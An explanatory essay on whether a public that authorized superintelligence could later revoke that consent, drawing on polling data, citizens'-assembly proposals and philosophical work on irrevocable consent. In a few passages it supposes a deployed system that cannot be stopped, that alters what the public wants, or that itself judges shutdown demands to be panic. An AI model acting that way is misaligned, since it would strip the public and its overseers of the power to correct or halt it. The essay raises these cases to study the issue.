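# Whether a public could withdraw its consent to superintelligence after deployment

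## What it would mean to authorize superintelligence and then take the permission back

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to running a company or planning a military campaign. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies have said they intend to. Since October 2025, a large group of scientists and public figures has campaigned for a prohibition that would last until several conditions are met, including public support for going ahead. Suppose the public votes yes, but a few years later, with the systems running, a majority wishes it had voted no. The question is whether the public could then take its permission back and, if not, whether the original vote was consent at all.

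As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They still fall short of superintelligence, and no public has voted on whether to permit it.

### The Statement and its poll

The campaign's founding text is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026.

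*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the launch press release (Hardin, 2026; dated March 2026 on the institute's site), lists a varied group of early signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. It might be more precise to call it a revisable refusal, meaning a decision to withhold permission now while leaving open the option of granting it later.

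The Statement's preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin uses "most". The difference would matter to anyone drafting a permit, since a system could beat every human at law and programming and still be mediocre at many other tasks. The stricter definition is more troubling for revocation, because a public would withdraw permission through campaigning, litigation, administration and computer security, which are all cognitive tasks.

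*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarizes a poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the Statement. In the poll, 64% of respondents favored holding off on superhuman AI or never developing it, and 5% favored developing it "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, describes the method in its full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It interviewed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks.

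The 64% combines two different opinions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Hardin's press release doesn't separate out the 30% and describes the whole 64% as support for waiting for scientific agreement.

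The same release also stretches the 5% figure, presenting it as support for the status quo of unregulated development. It quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Bryson Gillette counted 16% of adults as "bought in", a group that includes people content to leave development to normal business processes, and classed another 16% as ambiguous. Most respondents did want caution, but fewer than 95% said no.

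On these figures, the bought-in and ambiguous groups together make up about a third of adults. A majority for authorizing superintelligence would therefore need more than half of the 34% whose support depends on confirmed control, unless some of the "never" group changed their minds. Those conditional supporters would also have the clearest reason to want to withdraw their consent if the confirmation turned out to be wrong.

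Opinion could well move in either direction. Bryson Gillette found that 72% of respondents who scored high on a test of what current AI can do were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored low. This single survey shows only that people who know more answer differently, so it can't tell us whether anyone changed their mind.

Later polls point the same way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gathers five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration was still free to reject a slowdown, and did, because polls are not binding decisions. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) adds that polls give only broad indicators of how people may judge particular proposals.

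### What "buy-in" leaves open

The Statement requires public buy-in only before anyone lifts the prohibition. It doesn't require that support to last, and it gives no procedure for restoring the prohibition if it doesn't. If 70% of the public were in favour on the day of lifting and 30% five years later, both conditions would still have been met. This omission is understandable in a one-sentence appeal, but any law built on the appeal would have to deal with a loss of support.

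If scientists agree that superintelligence will be developed "controllably", as the first condition requires, that may mean someone can turn it off, but not necessarily the public. A system that perfectly obeys its developer or a government is under control, yet the public may still have no way to stop it if that developer or government wants to continue.

The kind of regulation people say they want has a similar gap. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and about as many wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with "extensive testing before deployment". Drug regulators also pull medicines off the market after approving them. The summary omits this power, which a public would need if it changed its mind.

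### Who could say yes

An authorization here means a public decision, made by vote, statute, licence or treaty, that permits superintelligence to be built and used. The absence of a prohibition does not count as one. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials are making the important choices "without any form of political accountability", and points out that nobody elected OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to decide which risks the world should accept. A public that dislikes this arrangement can demand a law, but it has no consent to withdraw, because it never gave any.

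The most familiar way to authorize superintelligence would be through one nation's voters. They could decide by referendum or elect a legislature that passes a statute, which could let an agency issue licences with conditions and an expiry date. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents favoured international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations, with technology companies fourth. Those preferences seem closer to licensing than to a referendum. National decisions are the easiest to undo on paper, since the body that passed a statute can normally repeal it. But people in other countries would live with the consequences without having had a vote, and a repeal would bind only companies and machines within the nation's jurisdiction.

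Several governments could instead act together by treaty. The United Nations has the beginnings of a forum for this. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that all 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and that in August 2025 the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Those two bodies assess evidence and build shared agreement, but they don't grant or cancel permits. A treaty would cover more countries than a statute and be harder to reverse. One public could make its own government leave, but the systems would keep running in the other member countries until their governments also agreed to stop.

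The most ambitious candidate is a worldwide citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate before reaching a view. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay by Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore had already called for global democratic approaches to AI in an article for Fortune (Landemore, 2023).

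The September 2026 essay begins with a race between companies inside a race between countries. No company can safely slow down while its competitors continue, and neither Washington nor Beijing wants to slow down before the other. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag if they all hold their places, but any who fear desertion settle for a hare. All the hunters prefer the stag, but they lack assurance that the others will stay. For AI, that assurance would require verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and work to risk thresholds the companies set cannot reassure a rival government.

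Landemore and Tang want the assembly to help slow AI down, so treating it as a body that might authorize superintelligence goes beyond their proposal. The extension is natural, though, because people with the standing to tell the world to wait would presumably also be the ones to consult about when the wait might end.

*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) describes a larger process in three tiers. AI chatbots would first consult people across the world and produce a draft set of principles within months. Participants would then deliberate with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referenda, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or supersede the earlier results. Landemore acknowledges that, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the outcome could not be enforced in court, though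 governments that flouted it would damage their reputations and lose access to joint research or chips.

The design includes revision, with slower and more careful stages correcting the quick ones. But if the assembly later turned against superintelligence, its objection would be no more enforceable than its approval had been. And if the assembly met once and dissolved, it is hard to see who would have the authority to object on its behalf.

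People have also long disagreed about whether citizens chosen by lot may decide anything. In an interview with demnext in *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore recalls the president of France's National Assembly telling members of a citizens' assembly on end-of-life care that they had "no legitimacy to decide". Anyone who holds that view would presumably regard a world assembly's approval as advice that elected governments could ignore from the start.

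### Three senses of taking it back

Whichever body gives the permission, "taking it back" can mean three things, which the example of a dam can illustrate. Suppose a government licenses a company to build a dam, and the reservoir floods a valley where people used to farm. Ten years later, a new government cancels the licence.

Cancelling a company's permission to dam a river is a legal revocation. It makes holding back the river illegal but does not lower the lake behind the dam. For superintelligence, legal revocation would mean repealing the authorization, so that anyone who kept the systems running would be breaking the law.

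Revocation is effective only if the systems stop and stay stopped. To revoke permission for a dam, somebody has to open the gates, drain the lake without flooding the towns downstream, and make sure that nobody closes the gates again. If those towns have come to depend on the dam's electricity, they will probably object. This is an example of dependence, in which people or institutions can no longer give up a system without serious loss or disruption.

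The dam makes this stage look easier than it might be for AI. A dam stands in one place and nobody can duplicate it overnight, whereas anyone who holds a trained AI model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, can copy them like any other file. A dam also doesn't make plans, while Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI to respondents as capable of strategic planning that can outmaneuver human organizations.

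Restoration goes further and gives the public back the choices it had before the authorization. Draining the lake does not do this. The orchards are dead, the families have sold up, and their children have grown up somewhere else. Some of this may return, and people could argue for years about how much would be enough to count as restoration. A public that managed to shut down superintelligence would likewise go on living with whatever the systems had invented, and without whatever skills and institutions people had let lapse.

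Legal and effective revocation can each happen without the other. A company might switch off a system it still has a licence to run, or a legislature might repeal an authorization while the system keeps running. A promise that a permission will be "revocable" therefore means little until the person making it explains which sense they intend.

### Why a yes and a no differ

A public that refuses superintelligence this year can vote again next year, with better evidence and most of what it turned down still available, but if it agrees, a later vote may not be able to reverse that decision. Economists call the added value of keeping later choices open "option value", and decision models can estimate when it is large enough to justify waiting.

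The asymmetry between authorizing superintelligence and refusing it would mostly disappear if effective revocation proved easy and reliable. It would also shrink if refusal proved hard to reverse, as some powerful people think it would. "Whoever wins AI, wins", President Trump told reporters in September 2026, in remarks that Hendrix quotes. On that view, a country that waits a year cannot recover its position by voting yes afterwards. Landemore and Tang report that "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument American companies and officials use against binding regulation. The argument is strong against one nation refusing alone, but much weaker against a refusal that rival governments share and can verify, since no country would then gain a lead.

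Waiting also harms people. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 58% of adults counted ending disease, aging and death as a good reason to develop superhuman AI. If it could cure diseases that nothing else will, some people who might have lived would die during the delay. Their deaths would be as permanent as anything that could follow from approval. The difference is that the public could still vote to end the delay.

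## Philosophical arguments on whether consent that cannot be withdrawn is consent

Consenting to an irreversible act is different from giving irrevocable consent. A patient who has her appendix removed can't get it back, but her consent to the operation is valid, and she could have withdrawn it at any point before the surgeon started to cut. Now suppose she signs a form telling the surgeon to operate next month even if she refuses on the day. The operation is the same, but she is now trying to give irrevocable consent, which she intends to hold even if she objects while the surgeon could still stop.

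Later regret doesn't undo consent to an irreversible act. In *Fickle Consent*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty imagines a woman who has recently become a hipster and asks for a trendy tattoo. The tattooist knows that fashions change and that she will come to regret it. Dougherty thinks it is still permissible to give her the tattoo, as long as she will enjoy it for long enough.

Permanent effects alone don't seem to void a public's consent either. If they did, voters couldn't validly approve a dam or a war. A public's consent to superintelligence would therefore not be void merely because some of the effects were irreversible. The difficulty begins when a majority objects to deployed systems that somebody could still switch off, and the operators reply that the public already agreed.

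### The canyon swing

*Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) gives the fullest recent argument against irrevocable consent. It starts with a video that went viral in 2013, in which a woman named Jessica stands on the edge of a cliff, about to drop a hundred metres on a rope. Her boyfriend, Clayton, counts down from five several times, and she fails to jump each time. She tells him repeatedly not to push her. He assures her that he won't, then pushes her and laughs. In a later interview, Jessica said that she had told Clayton earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he had done it.

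Sun thinks Clayton wronged Jessica by pushing her, even though Jessica had wanted her instruction to hold if she changed her mind. Consent is morally valid when it makes an otherwise wrong act permissible, and philosophers widely accept that it must be informed and uncoerced to do this. Sun adds that it must be revocable. On this view, Jessica revoked her instruction when she refused at the edge, so Clayton pushed her without consent.

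The first of Sun's two arguments is that people need to know more before consenting when the stakes are higher, and making consent irrevocable raises the stakes, much as a shopper examines a sweater more carefully if the store doesn't take returns. Jessica could watch dozens of canyon-swing videos and question all her friends and still not know how frightened she would be, because that is a fact about her future self rather than about canyon swings. Sun compares her to someone who tries on a dress and promises to wear it, unaltered, to a gala in a year. She may know everything about the dress without knowing what her body or taste will be like by then.

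Sun argues that Jessica gave valid consent but failed to make it irrevocable. Jessica knew enough to give ordinary consent but too little to give the irrevocable kind, and in such a case, Sun writes, "your consent is morally valid until you revoke it". By contrast, someone who agrees to surgery without knowing what it involves has given no valid consent from the start.

Sun doesn't discuss AI, but her reasoning carries over to a referendum that approves superintelligence and forbids any later vote from cancelling the approval. The approval could be valid even though the ban on cancelling it had no force. Developers would then have permission to build and run the systems only until the public withdrew its approval.

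Voters would also be in a worse position than Jessica, since nobody has a video of superintelligence to show them. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, notes that the information a rational person would need about an experimental technology is sometimes unavailable. If that is right, even revocable consent might count as uninformed, and therefore void from the start.

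People volunteer for medical trials whose results nobody knows. Kane (2026) points out in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that informed consent in nearly all studies includes the right to revoke it at any time. A volunteer who can leave when something goes wrong doesn't need to know beforehand everything that might go wrong. Similarly, the power to withdraw may be part of what would let a public consent to superintelligence without knowing what it will do. Without that power, voters would need knowledge they can't get.

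Sun concedes that the argument from information shows only that people know too little, not that irrevocability itself is wrong, so she offers a second argument. Philosophers usually say that the power to consent protects autonomy, meaning a person's ability to act on desires she endorses when she is thinking clearly. If it protected only autonomy, Jessica's calm instruction that morning would override her terrified refusal on the cliff. Sun argues that it also protects bodily integrity, meaning a person's experience of her own body as the place where her inner life meets the rest of the world. A frightened or confused person has that experience as much as a calm one does.

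Sun considers a woman who tells her family to put her in hospital against her will if she ever becomes suicidal. She later breaks down, and when they do as she asked, she begs them to stop. Sun thinks the family is right to go ahead but still infringes a right of hers, and takes as evidence that guilt, rather than mere discomfort, seems appropriate. Sun concludes that people have no authority to take away their future selves' ability to protect their own bodies.

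Sun discusses only high-stakes consent to what others do to our bodies, where "high-stakes" means that the consent prevents a serious moral wrong. She accepts that people can irrevocably consent to part with property, as when they give a present.

Because of those limits, the argument from bodily integrity doesn't cover most of what a superintelligence might do. It would apply if a system chose compulsory medical treatment for someone or used force against them, but not if it ran a tax office. A defender of permanent authorization might go further and compare it to giving away a painting, but the comparison is weak because a painting doesn't go on to make decisions about its former owner. Sun's argument from information is the better one to use here because it has no obvious connection to bodies.

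### Changing one's mind in a panic

Dougherty defends a similar rule, that present dissent "trumps" past consent, with an argument that covers property as well as bodies. In one example, Bethany tells her neighbor he or she may take a shortcut across her lawn, but then wrongly suspects the neighbor of stealing her garden gnome and withdraws permission. The neighbor must then stay off the lawn, even with proof of who the real thief is and every reason to expect Bethany to say later that crossing would have been fine.

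It is surprisingly hard to explain why people should be able to withdraw consent. Dougherty argues that autonomy can't explain it, because a person who follows her own earlier decision is still governing herself. Promises bind in this way, and we don't think that people who keep them have lost their freedom. Dougherty therefore asks which rule would serve people better, one that lets them withdraw consent or one that makes it binding, like a promise.

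Making consent irrevocable helps people who expect to lose their nerve and lets others make plans, but allowing withdrawal lets people use what they learn later and protects them from their own carelessness. Dougherty imagines Antonio, who is deeply in love and tells his boyfriend that he may enter Antonio's home whenever he likes. The two later become bitter enemies. Dougherty thinks most people would rather miss some benefits of irrevocable consent than give an enemy permanent access to their home. It is also easier to ask someone whether she agrees now than to establish what she agreed to last year, and on what conditions.

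Both advantages seem to apply to superintelligence, though Dougherty doesn't make that connection. A public would learn far more from the first year of operation than from any hearing beforehand. A new vote would also settle what people currently want, so lawyers wouldn't have to argue about what voters thought they were approving in a referendum ten years earlier. But Dougherty's case depends on unwanted access being worse than lost benefits. That assumption is less secure here, because someone who expects superintelligence to cure cancer could reasonably deny it.

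Dougherty makes an exception for some binding contracts. A landlord can't evict a tenant on a whim, because the tenant relies heavily on the landlord's continued consent and the landlord loses relatively little by having to honor it. A developer that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers could claim to have relied just as heavily on the public's permission. But the public might lose a great deal by having to honor that permission, in which case the second part of the justification would not apply.

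Even if the public had promised never to withdraw its consent, a developer would not be entitled to continue after it did. Dougherty accepts that people can make such promises and do wrong by breaking them, but holds that others must still respect the withdrawal. A government that had guaranteed a fifty-year licence to run superintelligent systems might therefore owe the holder an enormous sum for cancelling it in the tenth year, but the holder would still have to switch the systems off.

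Dougherty makes a bigger exception for dissent he calls ill-formed. In Homer's story, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. If their song drives him mad, the crew may ignore his pleas for release. Dougherty finds it plausible that a surgeon may likewise ignore a patient who agreed to surgery without anesthetic and, in pain and terror, asks to stop. Sun disagrees about the surgeon, arguing that fear and pain are legitimate reasons to withdraw consent and that people tend to underestimate them when calm. She also argues that the standard for giving consent should be high and the standard for revoking it low, because acting on someone's body without consent is a serious wrong, while holding back from someone who did consent usually isn't.

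Suppose a superintelligence causes a terrible accident and 70% of the public demands a shutdown the same week. The operators will probably say that people are panicking. On Dougherty's view of the surgeon, that might be a reason to carry on, but on Sun's it would not be. Sun's position looks stronger here, because the public's state of mind would be judged by the operators, a government that had backed them, or possibly the system itself, all of whom might want the system to continue. The law could also offer a remedy that Jessica didn't have on the cliff, by suspending the systems at once and requiring a second vote three months later, when people had calmed down.

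Dougherty also discusses the philosopher Andy Egan's stranger case of the Subtle Sirens, whose song changes what listeners want without driving them mad. Odysseus hears it and calmly and rationally decides to spend his life listening. Dougherty thinks the crew would then have to untie him, but an audience of philosophers disagreed by 27 votes to 10. For superintelligence, the reverse case is more worrying. A public might stop objecting because the systems had altered what it wanted, leaving no dissent to respect or ignore.

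### Getting the public's approval afterwards

A developer might hope that people will consent after deployment. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that consent can count even when it comes after the act. In his account, to consent is essentially to "not mind", in the sense of giving up any claim to press charges or demand compensation. People can take that attitude toward past acts as easily as future ones. For example, a graduate student cited Chwang's draft paper before asking permission, and Chwang said he didn't mind, though he had no particular wish for the citation.

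He distinguishes this from gratitude. If a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside, you can be glad about the outcome and still want the prankster to pay for the bag. Similarly, a public delighted with the medicines a superintelligence had invented would not thereby have consented to the superintelligence.

Sun thinks the timing of consent matters more than Chwang allows. A patient who needs surgery on a broken nose tells the surgeon not to do any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does it anyway, and the patient wakes up and loves his new nose. Sun holds that the surgeon still wronged him, and would have wronged him even if he had woken up angry and stopped minding a few years later.

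Even if Chwang is right, his defense of consent after the fact does little to support deploying superintelligence first and seeking people's consent later. He tries to show that every objection to consent after the fact applies equally to consent beforehand, and he accepts several restrictions on both.

He considers the objection that the person might die before she can approve, perhaps because lightning strikes her. He replies that if we judge actions by the evidence available at the time, a well-founded expectation of her approval is enough. A developer would need a similarly strong expectation that the public would approve, and it is hard to see what would support one when most Americans tell pollsters that developers should hold off on superhuman AI or never build it. Lightning is also the wrong comparison for a catastrophe that the system itself caused, because the developer could hardly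 blame bad luck if its own product had killed the people whose approval it was counting on.

Chwang also rules out approval that comes from brainwashing, because brainwashing bypasses a person's rational faculties. He admits that upbringing is harder to judge, because parents instill the values that lead children to approve of how their parents treated them, and the children never had a chance to object beforehand. Chwang thinks ordinary upbringing is acceptable and indoctrination isn't, but leaves open how to tell them apart. Approval from people who had grown up with superintelligence would be hard to judge for the same reason, particularly if the systems had taught them at school.

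Chwang says that a conscientious person has to consider whether the subject will mind afterwards as well as whether she minded before, which can count against acting. A developer with good reason to expect the public to regret its approval could not rely on the original vote alone, even under the theory most favorable to consent given afterwards.

### Consenting to a ruler

These examples are all brief, since a push off a cliff takes a second and even surgery usually ends within a day. Living under a superintelligence might be closer to a political relationship, and two of the most famous writers on political consent thought such consent could be permanently binding.

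Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagines a multitude who agree with one another to accept whatever ruler the majority chooses. They may not then change the form of government without the ruler's permission. They also can't accuse the ruler of breaking the agreement, because the ruler wasn't a party to it. Those who voted against the ruler are bound too, and if they refuse to submit, they return to a state of war, in which anyone may destroy them. Hobbes had lived through the English Civil War, and he thought the worst that any government does to its people in general is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war.

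Hobbes's theory could be used to argue for authorizing a superintelligence permanently, but his rules on sovereignty limit how a public could do so. If rival countries went back to racing one another whenever one public changed its mind, giving a single system irrevocable power might look like the only way to a stable peace. Yet Hobbes holds that people who already have a sovereign can't agree to obey a second one without the first one's permission. He also holds that if a sovereign appears to give away an essential power, such as command of the army, without openly renouncing sovereignty, the grant is void. So a government that licensed a superintelligence to run its defenses, and went on calling itself sovereign, could take the licence back, and it could bind itself only by abdicating.

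Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), writes that anyone who expressly consents to join a commonwealth is "perpetually and indispensably obliged" to remain its subject, unless some calamity dissolves the government or a public act ends the person's membership. This apparently irrevocable consent concerns belonging to a society rather than keeping a particular government in power. According to encyclopedia.com's introduction to the *Second Treatise on Government*, Locke treats a government as a trustee, and the people may take their power back if it abuses the trust.

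A licence to run a superintelligence looks more like Locke's trust, since it gives somebody power for a purpose. But Locke makes withdrawal conditional on abuse. If the system had behaved well and the public simply no longer wanted it, his theory would support withdrawal less than Dougherty's, which requires no reason.

Locke suggests that early communities gave one man authority without setting limits on it because they had never felt the oppression of a tyrant. They looked for ways to restrain rulers only after rulers had misused their power. This history is reassuring about human rulers, since later generations did manage to restrain them. It would be less reassuring about a first authorization of superintelligence if the voters were just as inexperienced and had no second chance.

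Operators might also appeal to what Locke calls tacit consent. He argues that anyone who owns land in a country, or even travels on its highway, agrees to obey its laws for as long as they do so. The obligation ends when they leave, and Locke assumes they can find another country or an empty place to start a new one. Kane doubts that people can fully opt out even of today's AI, since giving up a smartphone can mean losing touch with one's community. If superintelligence operated everywhere, people would have nowhere to go to avoid it, and it would make little sense to treat their continued use of it as agreement.

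Modern law contains at least one kind of consent to authority that the giver can't withdraw. According to *Personal Jurisdiction's Aberrant Theory of Consent* (2025), an article in the *American University Law Review*, consent to a US court's power is irrevocable, and can even be unintentional and uninformed. The article objects that this conflicts with what consent means elsewhere. The rule has an obvious practical purpose, since trials would be pointless if defendants could withdraw their consent whenever they were losing. But that purpose only justifies holding defendants to their consent until the trial is over.

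In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gives the best-known argument on the other side. He observes that most civilized countries treat a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery as void. The usual reason for leaving people's choices alone is respect for their liberty, but a person who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, so enforcing the sale would defeat the purpose of letting him choose. "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom", Mill concludes. He extends the argument well beyond slavery, saying that people should perhaps have some liberty to retract any contract that isn't about money or money's worth.

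Applied to a public, Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery would be that people have the vote so that they can direct their common life, and a vote that ended their ability to direct it would defeat the purpose of voting. This is a good argument, but it depends on how much the superintelligence took over. Mill acknowledges that the necessities of life constantly require people to accept limits on their freedom. Permanently giving up one option, such as running a particular industry without AI, would be a limit of that ordinary sort. The comparison with slavery fits only if the public loses its general power to make decisions.

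Mill thinks that someone who withdraws from an agreement still has obligations to people he encouraged to build their plans around his promise, and to third parties whom the arrangement has affected. But Mill denies that these obligations require him to carry out the contract "at all costs to the happiness of the reluctant party". Likewise, a public that shut down a superintelligence might have to arrange other treatment for patients who depended on the system. That could affect how quickly the public acted, but would not oblige it to keep the system forever. Mill also cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that engagements involving personal relations or services should bind only for a limited time, which for superintelligence would suggest a licence that expires.

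### Is deployment like surgery or like being governed?

Deploying a superintelligence would involve both acts that end and acts that continue. Once a company has published a model's weights, that act is over, but running the model requires somebody to keep paying for electricity, maintaining the computers and letting the system make decisions. Whether the public can withdraw its consent depends largely on which of these acts the consent covers.

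If deployment is a finished act, the public is like a patient whose appendix has been removed. Its consent was valid if it was informed and uncoerced, and it could have withdrawn that consent until launch. Afterwards it can regret the decision, but nobody is acting without its permission. Anyone who takes this view should want the vote to be extraordinarily careful and withdrawal to remain possible until the last moment before launch.

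If deployment is a continuing act, it needs consent for as long as it continues. The original approval could be valid and the first ten years of operation legitimate, but the eleventh would still lack consent if the public withdrew it at the end of the tenth. That approval would not justify continuing, and no one would have to show that the voters had been mistaken or tricked when they gave it.

Consent to any system that exercises authority over people seems better understood as continuing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, compares a governing superintelligence with central banks and constitutional courts, which also hold power without direct election. Rost argues that delegation to such bodies works because the legislature or electorate can monitor them, judge their performance and revoke their powers. A superintelligence might understand the public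 far better than the public understood it, which would undermine the monitoring. Rost also considers the theory that a ruler is like a fiduciary, someone who must act in another person's interest. Under that theory, the governed need not have chosen their fiduciary, but the arrangement must remain revocable.

A public could lose its power to withdraw consent even if the off switch still worked. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority depends on conditional authorization, and that authorization would become unconditional if a superintelligent agent shaped political decisions, since nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgment. That prediction seems too strong, because people often resist expert advice. But a public that had learned to trust the system on everything else might well hesitate to overrule it on whether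 it should keep operating.

A superintelligence that only designed drugs, for scientists to test and doctors to prescribe, would have no more authority over the public than a pharmaceutical company has. Running it would still be a continuing act, and one argument for revocability doesn't depend on authority. Van de Poel describes the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, because its effects on society become clear only once people use it. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2015) argues that if introducing a technology is a genuine experiment, it should in principle be possible to stop it when the results are bad.

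The hardest case for the continuing reading is a public that knowingly approves a system nobody will be able to stop. One could argue that the launch is the act and everything afterwards is its effect. If Jessica jumps willingly, she can shout in mid-air that she withdraws her consent, but nobody wrongs her by failing to catch her, and it would be absurd to say that she is falling without her consent.

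But Jessica is falling because of gravity, which makes no decisions about her, while a running superintelligence would keep making new decisions about matters that voters had never considered when they approved the launch. The same redescription would work for Mill's slave, since one could call forty years of servitude an effect of a signature that took a minute. Hardly anyone thinks that this makes the slavery consensual, because the master goes on giving orders. So when an irreversible launch puts people under lasting authority, calling it a single finished act doesn't avoid the objection to irrevocable consent.

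It does change who is to blame. If the operators can't stop the system, it makes little sense to accuse them of failing to stop it. The wrong would have been committed earlier, by the people who built it so that nobody could stop it. Sun separates whether an act is permissible from whether the person who does it is blameworthy. Someone who launched the system in good faith, relying on the support of a large majority, might deserve little blame for a situation that was still wrong.

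There is also a middle ground between valid consent and no consent. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, argues that consent is defective when the person who receives it is not sensitive to what the giver has decided. Defective consent still has some force, but the recipient owes the giver something, such as an apology, compensation or an explanation. Renzo is writing about individuals, but a developer that won a referendum and would have launched even if it had lost seems to fit the description fairly well. An operator that had the public's permission but had made no arrangements to notice if it lapsed might fit too.

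### From one person to a public

Some of these arguments don't carry over to a public, because it has no body and no single mind that can change. Sun's argument from bodily integrity supports protections for individuals, but it doesn't support giving a majority a special power to cancel a licence. Dougherty's point that each person is the final authority on what she currently wants is also weaker for a public, because a public's current will depends on who votes, on what question and under which rules.

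In an example Sun borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a young socialist nobleman arranges to give his future inheritance to the peasants and makes his wife promise to hold him to it, even if he becomes conservative and begs her not to. When he does, she feels that she owes loyalty to two different men. A public literally becomes a different group of people over time, as some voters die and children grow up. Locke accepted that a person's own consent could bind him for life, but insisted that nobody can by any compact "bind his children or posterity". Even on his view, a permanent authorization would start to lose its basis as soon as a new generation came of age.

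The larger problem is that a public never agrees unanimously. If 60% vote for superintelligence, the other 40% have not consented in the way that a patient consents to surgery, so they have no consent to withdraw. Van de Poel explains that requiring everyone's individual consent would not solve this, because it would give each affected person a veto, however large the benefits to society. A representative group could instead consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel doubts that a majority decision by such a group would still be informed consent, but suggests that it may be a different way of respecting people's autonomy, which could be justifiable in its own right.

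Locke's solution is that each person first consents to join the community and to accept what its majority decides, because unanimity is "next to impossible ever to be had". The 40% have then consented to the procedure, though not to the result. This is probably the best account of what it would mean for a public to authorize superintelligence, at least within one country, since there is no worldwide community whose members have agreed to accept the decisions of a global majority.

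If the losing side must accept superintelligence because a majority voted for it, then by the same reasoning the winning side must accept a shutdown if a later majority votes for one. People who still wanted the system would lose something important to them, as the original opponents did. An operator who relied on the first vote but rejected the second would need a reason why a majority can approve the system but cannot shut it down.

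Majorities can be narrow and unstable. Chwang worries about a person who changes her mind repeatedly up to the moment of action, so that nobody can tell which opinion to follow. A public split 51 to 49 could do the same for years, and nobody could keep stopping and restarting a system that hospitals and power grids depended on. A sensible authorization would therefore have to specify how large a majority could withdraw it and how long that majority had to last. If an earlier majority set these requirements high enough, a later one would be unable to withdraw the permission in practice.

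## Democratic theory on decisions that no later majority can undo

People who lose a vote usually accept the result, even if they think it was foolish, partly because they may win next time. A party that loses an election can campaign against the new government's laws, then repeal them if it wins the next one. If nobody could undo an authorization of superintelligence, its opponents would lose that reason to accept the result, and its supporters could not reverse it if they decided it was a mistake.

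### Why people accept a vote they lost

In *The Limits of Legitimation*, the sociologist Vobruba (2006) asks when an outvoted minority will accept the majority's decision instead of breaking away. He writes about the European Union, where the losers of a vote in Brussels are often a majority at home. He expects acceptance to depend on the decision's content, on time and on space.

A minority will accept a majority's decision more readily if both groups care about the same things to a similar degree. It is unlikely to accept a decision that threatens its existence but hardly matters to anyone else. Democracies often do not put such questions to a vote, and Vobruba gives the example of a minority's right to use its own language.

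The more final a decision looks, the less likely the losers are to accept it, because they have less hope of becoming the majority and reversing it. Where the losers live also matters, because those concentrated in one region can start to think of themselves as a separate people and may try to leave.

If nobody could switch superintelligence off, a later majority could not reverse the decision to deploy it. Opponents who think it might kill everyone would probably also have far more at stake than supporters who hope it will make them richer, although a supporter with an incurable disease might care just as much. Within one country, the opponents would probably be scattered, but in a worldwide vote whole nations could be on the losing side.

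Vobruba offers these conditions as hypotheses and doesn't test them. They are plausible, but we can't infer from them how many people would refuse to accept an irreversible decision, or what those people would do.

It might also be hard to tell whether the losing minority had accepted the decision. Following the sociologist Georg Simmel, Vobruba distinguishes a minority that recognizes the vote as the decision of the whole community from one that gives in because resistance would be useless. He thinks the difference shows only when the minority can leave. If superintelligence operated everywhere, nobody could leave, so a year without protest after the vote would be poor evidence that the opponents had accepted it.

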